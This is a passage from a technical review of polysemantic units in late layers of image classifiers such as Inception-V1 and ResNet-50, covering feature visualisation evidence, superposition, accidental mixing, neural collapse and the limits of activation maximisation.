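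Olah and colleagues used the weights of Inception-V1 to trace how it builds a unit that detects dog heads in any pose. Over three layers, some units detect heads facing left and others heads facing right, and the two groups inhibit each other. A later unit then receives positive input from both. The network thus separates the two cases before joining them, rather than learning a cruder detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. This unit therefore has several appearances because of how the network computes it, and not only because someone sorted its images into groups.

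### Blends in the fully connected layers

When Nguyen and colleagues examined hidden units, they saw no clear variety among the images for a single unit in the first two layers. From the third layer on, these images began to differ in rotation and colour, then in the number of objects, and eventually in the kind of scene. But in the two fully connected hidden layers just before the logits, many images seemed to combine different objects.

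Activation maximisation for one unit in the first of these layers produced something like a turtle crossed with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the unit most strongly included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, which suggests that it detects "something underwater", but photographs further down the ranking showed bells, human faces and trucks. Starting the ascent from an average of faces or cars still produced much the same turtle with goggles. For another unit in the same layer, starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck led to a yellow dog.

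Nguyen and colleagues tried to find out which pixels activated the unit. Deconvolution gave maps too noisy to read. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the activation back through the network and divides it among the pixels, highlighted the outlines of divers and turtles, but also of a bell, heads and car wheels. They could not tell whether the unit responded to a ring shaped vaguely like goggles, responded to several unrelated things, or carried only part of a code that makes sense across many units.

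Some of the variety is built into the procedure. The validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so the top 1,000 for any unit must come from at least 20 classes, however selective the unit is. The same effect appears in the logits. The top photographs for the "ostrich" logit included clusters of lizards and of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, and ascents started from such clusters often produced ostriches. The faces and trucks may likewise be weak stimuli for the turtle unit. The 15 photographs that activate it most strongly are better evidence, and they share a theme. Not all the hidden units were blends. Nguyen and colleagues also show penultimate-layer units whose ascents kept returning to one recognisable thing, such as an arch or a quail-like bird.

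### Cat faces, cat legs and cars

Unit 4e:55 in Inception-V1 is a stronger candidate for a unit with unrelated meanings. *Feature Visualization* first described the unit, whose diverse maximising images showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later argued that the cats and cars have no property in common.

Olah and colleagues found that separate images for the unit showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Each image contained details specific to its own object, which a detector for a shared property would not require. If the unit detected the smooth, rounded surfaces that both cats and cars have, for instance, gradient ascent could build such a surface out of anything, so the images should show many sorts of rounded things.

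The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Part of the evidence comes from images optimised with a diversity term, which can add unrelated details. The dataset examples support the argument without this problem, because real photographs of cats and cars also excite the unit. But neither kind of image can rule out that the cats and cars share a property nobody has thought of.

Later retellings have made the case sound more settled. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, describes a test of whether the unit detects "sleekness", in which case it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. According to the site, researchers have run experiments like this and found that such units respond only to cats and cars. The two original articles describe no test with other sleek animals, and the first also lists foxes among the things the unit responds to.

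Units with several meanings make it harder to trace how a network works. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can study them separately.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) reports a unit similar to 4e:55 but closer to the logits. This unit, number 233 in module 5a, seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. The paper shows dataset examples for it, but not the separate maximising images that supported the case for 4e:55. A wet nose and a metal pole can both have bright highlights, so it is harder to rule out that the unit responds to a shared visual property. The network was a version of Inception-V1 with an extra normalisation step, so its unit 233 may not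 match unit 233 in the original network.

*PURE* (2024) found that unit 1381 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 responds to both printed letters and orcas. *PURE* groups a unit's images by the circuits behind the response, meaning the earlier units that contribute to it, and it could separate the letters from the orcas. This is evidence against a common cause, such as both being strongly black and white, because a single property would more likely excite the unit through a single circuit. However, the number of groups is chosen in advance. Unit 141 seemed to have three meanings, and dividing its images into two groups did not separate them well.

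These units are especially hard to study with activation maximisation. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) examines channel 1660 in the same layer, which responds to two classes, and notes that a maximising image may show only one concept, or merge the two into something harder to interpret. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), the image for a unit that responds to apples, sports and net-like patterns was uninterpretable, but images made for separate directions looked more like the photographs in each group.

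### Concepts spread over many units

A unit can also be hard to interpret because it represents only part of a feature. Olah and colleagues found an example by following the weights from a car detector in module 4c, which responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next module has no single car detector and spreads the car feature over several units that seem to mainly detect dogs.

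The weights show that the network can mix features it had already separated, which matters for units such as 4e:55. The network had told cars and dogs apart before it combined them in one unit. Olah and colleagues explain the mixing by superposition, but the weights alone don't establish that explanation.

If such mixing became more common towards the end of the network, single units there should be harder to read. That is roughly what the appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes. It shows images for every channel from module 3a to 5b, with short comments on each module:

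| Module of Inception-V1 | What the comments describe |
|---|---|
| 4c | Wheels, palm trees, houses and dogs on leashes; the most rewarding module to explore |
| 4d | Particular kinds of animal snout, but also the first units with several unrelated concepts |
| 4e | Particular species, or several concepts that usually look alike |
| 5a | Images harder to interpret, though the concepts are often still specific |
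| 5b | Images "mostly nonsensical collages"; units without particularly meaningful concepts |

According to the comments on 5a, the images become hard to read, but many units still have a clear subject, such as candles or brass instruments. In the comments on 5b, the subjects themselves seem to disappear, although a reader can still identify some of them by combining diverse images with dataset examples. Most mixtures in 4e are of things that look alike, such as satellite dishes and sombreros, so the cat-and-car unit, the field's standard example of unrelated meanings, may be unusual even within that module.

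Activation atlases give a very different impression of 5b. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made images for combinations of units that occur together in real photographs. They passed a million ImageNet photographs through Inception-V1 and recorded the activations of all the units in a module at one random position in each. They then arranged these million vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together, drew a grid over the map, and averaged the vectors in each cell. Finally they made an image for each average v by maximising

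(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

where h is the vector of activations that the new image produces. This is the ordinary product h · v multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. For example, if v is (1, 1), the activations (10, 0) and (5, 5) both give a product of 10. With n = 1 the first scores only 7.1, because its proportions are wrong, and the second still scores 10. The ascent therefore can't succeed by driving up one unit alone.

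The resulting maps have recognisable regions even in 5b, where they correspond more closely to the classes than in earlier modules. In module 4d, separate regions for windows, cranes and water support "fireboat". In 4c, sand and water are distinct and both support "sandbar", but by 5b they have merged into one image. Optimising for a typical combination of units in 5b therefore produces readable images, even though optimising for a single unit there produces collages.

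The readable images support the idea that single units are the wrong thing to study in layer 5b, but they don't show that each image represents one feature. An image made from an average of similar activations will tend to look like the photographs that produced them. The merging of sand and water may partly reflect wider receptive fields, since one position in 5b can depend on the whole beach. The results also depend on how the activations are grouped. When Carter and colleagues averaged over clusters instead of grid cells, the images looked worse to them, and they warn that a badly chosen grid can hide important features.

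The combinations do not always have a single meaning either. Comparing the evidence for "grey whale" and "great white shark", Carter and colleagues found an image in the atlas that seemed to represent both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. They tested this by pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top class to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and produced the intended class in about two cases out of five. When they could choose the best size and corner for each photograph, the rate rose to about one in two. Unlike a gallery of images, this experiment shows that the overlap affects the network's classifications. It also shows that visual resemblance can explain a mixture of objects whose names seem unrelated.

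Black and colleagues offer further evidence that a layer can distinguish concepts that its individual units do not. They clustered whole activation vectors from part of module 4c, and most clusters had a single meaning, such as a particular type of animal. This is partly expected, because similar images tend to give similar activations in any useful layer, and 4c is in the middle of the network.

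Their measurements on later layers rely less on judgement. Every ReLU after a given layer is either on or off, and these on/off patterns divide the layer's activation space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, the rest of the network acts as a single linear function plus a constant. Black and colleagues measured the density of polytope boundaries between two photographs by counting the ReLUs that switch between their activations and dividing by the distance between those activations. In a trained network, the boundaries were denser between photographs of different classes than between photographs of the same class. The difference was small, but it grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network. The last layers seem to separate the classes more sharply, even though their single units are harder to label.

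### How researchers choose and name units

Most of these units were published because somebody found them striking. Nguyen and colleagues say they hand-picked which hidden units to show, in order to display the variety. *PURE* concentrates on units with well-separated groups of images, although it also shows some that respond to one feature or to several similar features. Selection can make a layer look tidier or more mixed than it is, depending on what the researcher wants to illustrate.

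*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes randomly chosen units from the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, each as a weighted sum of concepts. One description combines lemurs, cups and several breeds of dog. Another combines ocarinas, birdhouses, rodents and harmonicas. Mixtures therefore appear even in a random sample, although the second unit may simply respond to small dark circles, such as the finger holes of an ocarina, the entrance of a birdhouse and the eyes of a mouse.

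How many meanings a unit has often depends on whether the observer names objects or shapes. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* presents one unit as having a single meaning because it responds to elliptical shapes, although these appear in many categories of object. By that standard, a unit that responds to sombreros and satellite dishes would also have a single meaning, since both are wide, shallow and round.

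It is also unknown how common each kind of unit is. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* covers every channel in its modules, but describes them with words such as "many" and "usually" instead of counts. A small random sample would not give a precise answer either. If 5 of 20 units chosen at random from the 2,048 in ResNet-50's penultimate layer each had unrelated meanings, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such units in the whole layer would run from about 9 to 49 per cent.

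## Mathematical accounts of why late-layer units mix features

There are several mathematical explanations for why late-layer units mix features, and they differ on whether mixing requires a layer to have fewer units than features.

### The class scores do not fix the axes

The final linear layer computes the class scores as z = Wh + b, where h is the list of penultimate activations. Take any invertible matrix R, meaning any way of mixing the units that a second matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Replace h with Rh and W with WR⁻¹. Then

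(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh,

so every image keeps its scores, its probabilities and its loss, although each unit may now respond to something different.

The invented layer with two units, in which cats give (3, 3) and cars give (3, 0), shows that a unit's responses can change while the logits stay the same. Suppose the cat logit equals unit 2 and the car logit equals unit 1 minus unit 2. If unit 1 is replaced with that difference, cats give (0, 3), cars give (3, 0), and the car logit equals the new unit 1. Both versions give the right class a logit of 3 and the wrong class a logit of 0, but the original unit 1 responds to both cats and cars, while the new one responds only to cars.

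*Toy Models of Superposition* applies this argument to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, and concludes that their individual coordinates are no more likely to be meaningful than any other direction. It calls a set of axes a privileged basis if something in the network makes those axes different from all others. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units, but they still may not.

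The argument is incomplete for an image classifier. It shows that h and Rh can produce the same scores, but the earlier layers must also be able to produce Rh, and training must be as likely to find Rh as h.

### What can favour the units' own axes

The ReLU is the clearest reason to expect special axes, because it acts on each unit separately. It turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the results differ, a network can't in general rotate its units before a ReLU and undo the rotation afterwards. Only reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers can always be undone in this way.

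The ReLU also restricts which features can share a unit. Suppose two features each produce activations with no negative values. Their directions v and w are perpendicular only if Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ = 0, and since no term in the sum is negative, every term must be zero. Perpendicular features of this kind therefore cannot share a unit. But a classifier can work well even when feature directions are not perpendicular, as the cats and cars example shows.

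Average pooling adds nothing to this. It treats every channel alike, so averaging the rotated channels gives the same result as rotating the averages:

(1/49) Σₚ Rh(p) = R[(1/49) Σₚ h(p)].

Max pooling depends on the axes because it picks the largest value in each channel separately, but ResNet-50 uses it only once, near the input.

The optimiser matters less than one might expect. In gradient descent, with or without momentum, rotating the penultimate axes rotates the gradient for the final weights in the same way, so those weights follow the same path, rotated. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, rules out some choices of R, such as one that shrinks h and enlarges W, but it does not rule out rotations, because they leave the sum unchanged. The Adam optimiser scales the step for each weight separately, so its updates do depend on the choice of axes, but that alone does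 not show that it places one feature on each unit.

A penalty on the sum of absolute activations more directly favours concentrating a feature on one unit. The activations (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, but the penalty is 7 for the first pair and 5 for the second. The standard recipe for ResNet-50 contains no such penalty, which leaves the ReLU as the main influence in an ordinary classifier. Experiments that rotate a layer's axes can test how strong that influence is.

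### More features than units

Superposition, the best-known explanation of polysemantic units, starts from a shortage. The main experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition* compresses a list f of n feature values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore the list:

h = Vf,  f̂ = ReLU(VᵀVf + c).

Column vᵢ of V is the direction of feature i, and c contains one learned constant per feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

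If the final ReLU is left out, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖vᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(vⱼ · vᵢ)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the error from reading one feature and also picking up others with overlapping directions. In this linear network, the added interference always cancels the gain from an extra feature, so the best solution keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

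If only one feature is present, a negative overlap produces a negative reading for the others, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the overlap adds no error. With five features and two dimensions, the trained network kept only the two most important features when the features were dense. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

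*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through an even smaller case by hand. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder reads the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). It fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature and always outputs 0 for the other. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. Sharing gives a lower error only when p is below 0.5.

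Decoding depends on the nonlinearity, because the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. The penultimate layer feeds into a linear layer, but the softmax that follows can also filter out some of the interference. If the correct class has a logit of 10, interference that raises a rival's logit from 0 to 1 raises the rival's probability only from about 0.00005 to 0.00012.

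With many units there is a great deal of room for overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the largest overlap among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions:

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| ≥ √[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))].

For 20,480 features in 2,048 units, the limit is only about 0.021, so the directions can be nearly perpendicular if an arrangement close to the limit exists. But each feature must involve at least one unit, and there are ten times as many features as units, so the average unit takes part in at least ten features. If a layer represents more features than it has units, some units must mix features, regardless of the ReLU's effect.

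However, the hidden values in these models can be negative, unlike penultimate activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore includes a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, with ten features and five units. When each feature was present at least half the time, every unit was dedicated to one feature. At roughly 20 to 50 per cent, three features had their own units and three more shared the other two. At 5 to 8 per cent, all five units were mixed and together represented eight features. So one layer can contain both dedicated and mixed units, as layers in real classifiers seem to.

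These diagrams show the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, so they reflect what is possible more than what a single run typically produces. The hidden ReLU also contributes little to the model. If that layer has a bias, training shifts the units into the positive range, where the ReLU has no effect.

Other toy models support the general idea but not every detail. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats a layer's dimensions as a limited resource divided among features. In its model, many features receive either a full dimension or none, and features share dimensions only at particular combinations of importance and sparsity. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), units became more mixed as features became more frequent, the opposite of the trend in the ReLU model. Sparsity alone therefore does not reliably predict mixed units, and its effect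 depends on the task and the training.

### Whether the penultimate layer is short of units

ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate units and 1,000 classes. If classes were the only features, each could have its own unit, with 1,048 left over. The classifier also uses at most 1,000 directions of the layer, because any part of h perpendicular to all 1,000 rows of W has no effect on the scores. Superposition can therefore explain mixing in this layer only if the layer represents many features besides the classes.

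The layer may well represent more features than it has units. An image of a grocery store can show a shopfront or a row of artichokes, and the network may represent the two separately before the logit adds them. The layer may also represent parts, textures and backgrounds that help with many classes. A few such features per class would bring the total above the layer's 2,048 units. The shortage of units would be more severe in Inception-V1, which has only 1,024 penultimate units for the same 1,000 classes.

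Unlike the toy networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a classifier doesn't have to reconstruct every feature it receives. If furry ears and whiskers matter only as evidence for "cat", the last hidden layer can add them together and discard the difference between them. The paper reports a similar result for two features a and b that always occur together when there is room for only one. The network keeps (a + b)/√2 and drops (a − b)/√2. A unit that carried such a sum would mix two features in the data, but a person would probably see one sensible object.

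Settling the matter would require counting the features, and nobody knows how to do that. A list of the things that excite each unit isn't enough. In the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover each of them to a stated accuracy. Two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other and at 45 degrees to the unit axes don't meet this definition, although both units respond to both features. In toy models researchers can read the directions from the weights, but in a trained classifier they have to estimate them, for example with sparse autoencoders.

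### Mixing by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes one way features can come to share a unit even when there are enough units for each to have its own. The weights start out random, so some unit will by chance respond a little more than the others to a given feature, and training strengthens that response. If the same unit happens to start out responding most to two unrelated features, it may end up representing both.

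A rough calculation shows how often this could happen. Suppose there are n features, and each settles on whichever of m units favours it at the start. Any two features have a 1/m chance of choosing the same unit, so the expected number of pairs that do is

n(n − 1)/(2m).

For 1,000 features and 2,048 units, this is about 244 pairs. Doubling the number of units halves it to 122. Extra units therefore reduce accidental mixing but don't eliminate it, whereas superposition in the strict sense has no reason to occur once there are as many units as features.

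Later training often doesn't separate the pairs, because a mixed unit doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Once the loss is close to zero, almost no gradient remains to separate them. Features that rarely appear in the same photograph are especially likely to stay together, because the network seldom has to distinguish a unit's response to one from its response to the other.

According to Shi and colleagues, the work on accidental mixing establishes the mechanism in simplified settings and also finds it in trained models. In the simplified settings, noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations preserves the shared units. Ordinary classifiers lack that penalty, so a feature in them might spread over many units, and the figure of 244 would then be too low or meaningless. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* gives some evidence that spare units don't guarantee that each unit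 carries a single feature. Adding units increased the number of single-feature units, but their share of the layer peaked at one unit per feature and then fell.

Both accounts could apply to the same layer. They predict different effects from widening it, but testing those predictions would require a classifier with a known number of features.

### Classes that collapse to points

Superposition and accidental mixing could occur in any layer. Neural collapse is specific to the end of the network. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models on seven sets of images, including a subset of ImageNet with 600 photographs per class. They continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly, and recorded the penultimate activations along the way. Four things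 happened together:

1. The activations of all training images in a class drew together towards their mean, μ_c.
2. The class means, measured from the mean of all classes μ_G, approached equal lengths and equal angles. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them approached −1/(C − 1), which is as far apart as C equally spaced directions can be.
3. The final layer's weights for each class came to point the same way as that class's centred mean, μ_c − μ_G.
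4. The network's decision came to match a simple rule: choose the class whose mean is nearest.

For 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two centred class means is −1/999, so they are almost perpendicular. The four properties don't depend on what the classes look like, so the means for two breeds of terrier are as far apart as those for a terrier and a teapot.

The properties also leave the orientation open. Papyan and colleagues define the ideal arrangement up to scale and rotation, so it is the same arrangement however it lies relative to the unit axes. Three classes in a plane show what that means for a single unit. Their centred means point in directions 120 degrees apart, and the two units read the horizontal and vertical coordinates:

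| Orientation | Unit | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Original | 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Rotated by 30° | 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Rotated by 30° | 2 | ½ | ½ | −1 |

In the original orientation, unit 1 distinguishes class A from the others. After the rotation, unit 2 responds equally to classes A and B. If A is ostriches and B is fire engines, unit 2 looks polysemantic, and a search for a shared visual property would find nothing. Yet the rotation doesn't change the distances between classes, or the scores if the final weights are rotated too.

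Real classifiers have many more classes, which makes randomly oriented units even less distinct. If we ignore the ReLU for now, a unit's values for 1,000 classes would look roughly like draws from a bell curve. On average, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the second about 2.9 and the tenth about 2.3. No class would stand out, and the top ten would be an arbitrary mix.

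Some readings in the table are negative because they are relative to the average over all classes. Adding 1 to those of the mixed unit gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), which a ReLU unit can produce. The ReLU therefore permits the mixed orientation, but this orientation can require larger activations. With a third unit available, the three classes could instead give (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting their average yields the same arrangement, with angles of 120 degrees, but every unit is now pure. The sum of squared activations is 1 per image. Keeping the classes equally far apart with the two rotated units, and no negative values, requires a sum of at least 1.83 per image on average. Anything in training that discourages large activations therefore favours the pure units, provided the layer has enough units.

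Theoretical work supports the same conclusion in restricted cases. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies shallow networks trained on data in which inputs from different classes do not point in similar directions. It proves that early in training, while units are aligning with classes, a unit assigned to one class does not start firing for more inputs from other classes. Photographs do not meet this condition, so the proof does not cover ResNet-50, but it does show that neural collapse need not produce mixed units.

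### How far real networks collapse

Whether trained ReLU layers end up closer to the pure arrangement or the mixed one has to be measured. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) report some relevant measurements in *Topological Neural Collapse*, although their aim was to study correlations between units. They trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units on four sets of small images. In the last hidden layer, the spread within classes fell to a tiny fraction of the spread between them. The distance from perfectly equal spacing started between 0.70 and 1.27 and fell to between 0.19 and 0.27, so the second property was only partly in place.

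They also counted the units that stayed at zero for every training image of a given class. On average, these units made up 24 per cent of the layer for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 56 per cent for CIFAR-100, which has 100. They mention theoretical models of ReLU features in which the class means barely overlap, and suggest this as one possible source of the silent units.

However, the counts are far from the pure arrangement. If each unit fired for at most one of 10 classes, at least 90 per cent of the units would be silent for an average class. The actual share is 24 per cent, so the average unit responds to at least one image in each of seven or eight classes. In the CIFAR-100 networks, the average unit does so for about 44 of the 100 classes. This is the most direct evidence here that collapsed classes can share units, but it is weaker than it looks. The count treats a faint response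 to one image the same as a strong response to all of them, so a nearly pure unit could still count as active for most classes.

Collapse may also be less complete in the classifiers that people usually visualise. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 passes through ImageNet's photographs, without random crops or other alterations. Typical training recipes for ResNet-50 alter the photographs and stop earlier, before the training error approaches zero. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), which proposes a way to train for the collapsed arrangement, says that standard training does not enforce it in practice.

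Neural collapse may not extend beyond the training images. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) reports conflicting findings. Hui and others found collapse only on the training set, while Galanti and others found that it carried over to test images and even to new classes. Images from activation maximisation are even further from the training data. If every training photograph of an ostrich gives a unit the value ½, the ascent could still find an image that gives 5.

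Hidden layers before the last one collapse too, but less. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured this collapse throughout a fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18, on five sets of small images. The spread within classes shrank mostly in the earlier layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means continued to even out to the end of the network. If collapse is a cause of mixed units, the mixing should build up over several layers instead of appearing suddenly in the last.

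This fits the observation in *Feature Visualization* that images from Inception-V1 become harder to read over the last few modules. But a growing shortage of units, or a search that works less well in deep layers, would also fit that observation, and *Feature Visualization* did not measure collapse in the network.

Parker and colleagues also found an exception on CIFAR-100, the dataset with the most classes, where the spread within classes did not fall significantly over training. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, who modelled their networks on the fully connected one in that paper, report that it fell from 48 to 0.0013 in the last layer for the same images. The published settings are very similar, so they do not readily explain the conflict. The exception matters for ImageNet, which neither group tested.

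Even where the classes do collapse, some structure survives inside them. Yang and colleagues merged the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cars with frogs. The features of a ResNet-18 trained on the five labels collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but within each cluster the two original classes still formed separate groups after 1,000 epochs. The researchers split each cluster in two without using the original labels, trained a linear classifier on the result, and reached over 93 per cent accuracy on the original 10 classes, about the same as the network achieves when trained on all 10 labels.

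This experiment also mixes features on purpose, through its labels. The label "aeroplane or dog" trains the network to treat the two alike, so a unit that follows this class will respond to both. The small differences that remain between them could also affect visualisation. Activation maximisation can exaggerate a direction along which real photographs hardly vary, so an image might show a distinction between aeroplanes and dogs that has almost no effect on the unit's response to photographs. This is a conjecture, because Yang and colleagues did not make such images.

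### What a mixed unit does to the image

Whatever causes the mixing, its effect on a maximising image depends on whether the features can appear together. Consider a unit with the activation

u = 0.8a + 0.6b,

where a and b are the strengths of two features, each between 0 and 1. If an image can contain both at full strength, the maximum is a = b = 1, where u = 1.4. The image shows both features, and a person may notice that they are unrelated.

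Now suppose that they compete, so that a + b ≤ 1. In a channel averaged over positions, a and b might be the shares of the image that cats and cars fill. The best choice of b is then 1 − a, and

u = 0.8a + 0.6(1 − a) = 0.6 + 0.2a.

This is largest at a = 1 and b = 0, where u = 0.8, so the optimised image contains only cats. A picture full of cars would still give 0.6, three quarters of the maximum. The top-ranked dataset examples can also omit cars. If enough photographs have a above 0.75 and no cars, they all score above 0.6 and fill the top of the ranking.

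Starting from a = b = 0, gradient ascent follows the gradient (0.8, 0.6) and reaches the limit at about a = 0.57 and b = 0.43, where u = 0.71. From there it can increase u only by replacing car with cat, and the slope along the limit is about one seventh of what it was before. If the program stops there, the image is a blend, although the true maximum is a cat alone.

When the weights are equal, as for the unit that outputs ½ for two classes, maximising the activation favours neither class. If u = 0.5a + 0.5b and a + b = 1, every mixture gives u = 0.5. The starting noise and the penalties then determine whether the image shows ostriches, fire engines or pieces of both. This is one possible origin of the collages in late layers. The third class, for which the unit outputs −1, never leaves a visible mark on the image because the ascent avoids it.

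Repeating the search helps only if the features compete more strongly. Under the limit a + b ≤ 1, with weights of 0.8 for cats and 0.6 for cars, every run that continues for long enough ends with cats. Under a stricter limit, such as √a + √b ≤ 1, an even blend has a = b = 0.25 and gives only 0.35, much less than pure cats at 0.8 or pure cars at 0.6. Pure cats and pure cars are then separate peaks, and an ascent that starts close enough to the cars will end there.

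## What a maximising image can and cannot show about a unit

Even a clear maximising image may be a poor guide to how a unit responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes maximising images the way it processes photographs. They also proved limits on what anyone can infer about a unit from its maximum and minimum.

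### Following the image through the network

Researchers use maximising images to explain how a network responds to natural images, and Geirhos and colleagues base their experiment on that purpose. They reason that if an image made for the "ostrich" logit explains how the network recognises ostriches, it should excite much the same units on the way to the logit as photographs of ostriches do. If it raises the logit through different units, it explains that other route rather than how the network recognises ostriches.

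They tested logits because the label tells us which photographs each one should respond to. From Inception-V1's 1,000 classes they picked 10 at random and made 10 images for each with the method of *Feature Visualization*. They took photographs from ImageNet's validation set, left out those that the network misclassified, and recorded activations at 138 layers and sub-layers. At each one they calculated three average similarities:

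- r_same, between photographs of the same class;
- r_other, between photographs of different classes;
- r_max, between photographs of a class and the maximising images for that class.

The measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations within each image and compares the two rankings. Activations of (5, 3, 1, 0) and (50, 20, 9, 2) have a correlation of 1 because the order is the same. This suits the comparison, since maximising images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do. The researchers then put the result on a common scale:

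score = (r_max − r_other) / (r_same − r_other).

A score of 1 means the maximising images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means the maximising images resemble photographs of their class no more than photographs of another class do. For example, if r_same is 0.30, r_other is 0.20 and r_max is 0.22, the score is 0.2.

The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where photographs of a class were about as similar to its maximising images as to photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. The scores rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a maximising image may differ from photographs in edges and simple textures, but the low scores continued into layers that *Feature Visualization* associates with parts of objects and complex patterns.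 They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

The rise near the end is only weak reassurance. The ascent raises the class logit, a weighted sum of the penultimate units, so some penultimate units with large weights for that class must be active, however the image activated them. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in a late layer can come from different paths through the earlier layers.

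### Reading a score of zero

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the maximising images fail simply because they are unlike the training data by recalculating r_same and r_other with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of ImageNet's classes, and standard models are about 10 to 15 per cent less accurate on them. NINCO has only photographs of things outside those classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same class were still much more alike than an ImageNet photograph and a maximising image were, except in the last few layers.

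Unfamiliar objects therefore do not explain the low scores. But both collections consist of photographs, so the control can't rule out that the maximising images fail because they don't look like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues allow for this, saying that distribution shift either plays no role or is much larger than the shift from ImageNet to NINCO.

A maximising image could therefore score about 0 even if it contains features specific to ostriches. Photographs of an ostrich and a pizza have much in common, such as natural lighting, a main subject near the middle and a less detailed background. A maximising image may lack all of this, which would lower its score, while its ostrich features would raise it, and the two effects could roughly cancel. Comparing ostrich images with photographs of pizza as well would help to separate these effects, but the test does not include that comparison.

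Layout may also affect the correlation, because it treats every position separately. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 values, from 64 channels at each of 112 × 112 positions. An image covered in ostrich heads will differ from a photograph of one ostrich even when the same channels respond. Photographs also differ from each other in layout, which lowers r_same, but they seldom repeat one part across the whole frame.

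Some of the difference may be desirable. *Feature Visualization* recommends optimisation partly because it separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. An image of an ostrich's head without the usual grassland should leave grass detectors inactive, but that would lower its score.

The opposite error is also possible. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass, a maximising image of a realistic cow in a field would pass the test but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. They therefore describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for an image to be trustworthy.

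The experiment covers one visualisation method and ten logits of one network. Extending it to hidden units would be difficult because they have no labelled photographs to use as a standard. A unit's dataset examples could replace them, but they might be an unreliable standard for a polysemantic unit. For example, photographs of cats and cars probably activate unit 4e:55 through different earlier units, so r_same could be low regardless of the maximising image.

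### Predicting a unit from its extremes

The theorems assume that the search finds the unit's true maximum and minimum. They treat the unit as a function f that maps an image x to an activation, with pixel values and activations scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The search then gives the images x_max and x_min that activate the unit most and least, along with their activations, f_max and f_min. Geirhos and colleagues count knowing these as understanding only if it helps to predict f(x) for other images. They consider three levels of success: predicting the exact value, predicting it to within some error, and predicting only whether it is closer to f_max or to f_min.

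If we guess that a unit's activation on every image is halfway between its minimum and maximum, the error is at most (f_max − f_min)/2. The question is whether knowing the maximising and minimising images allows a better guarantee.

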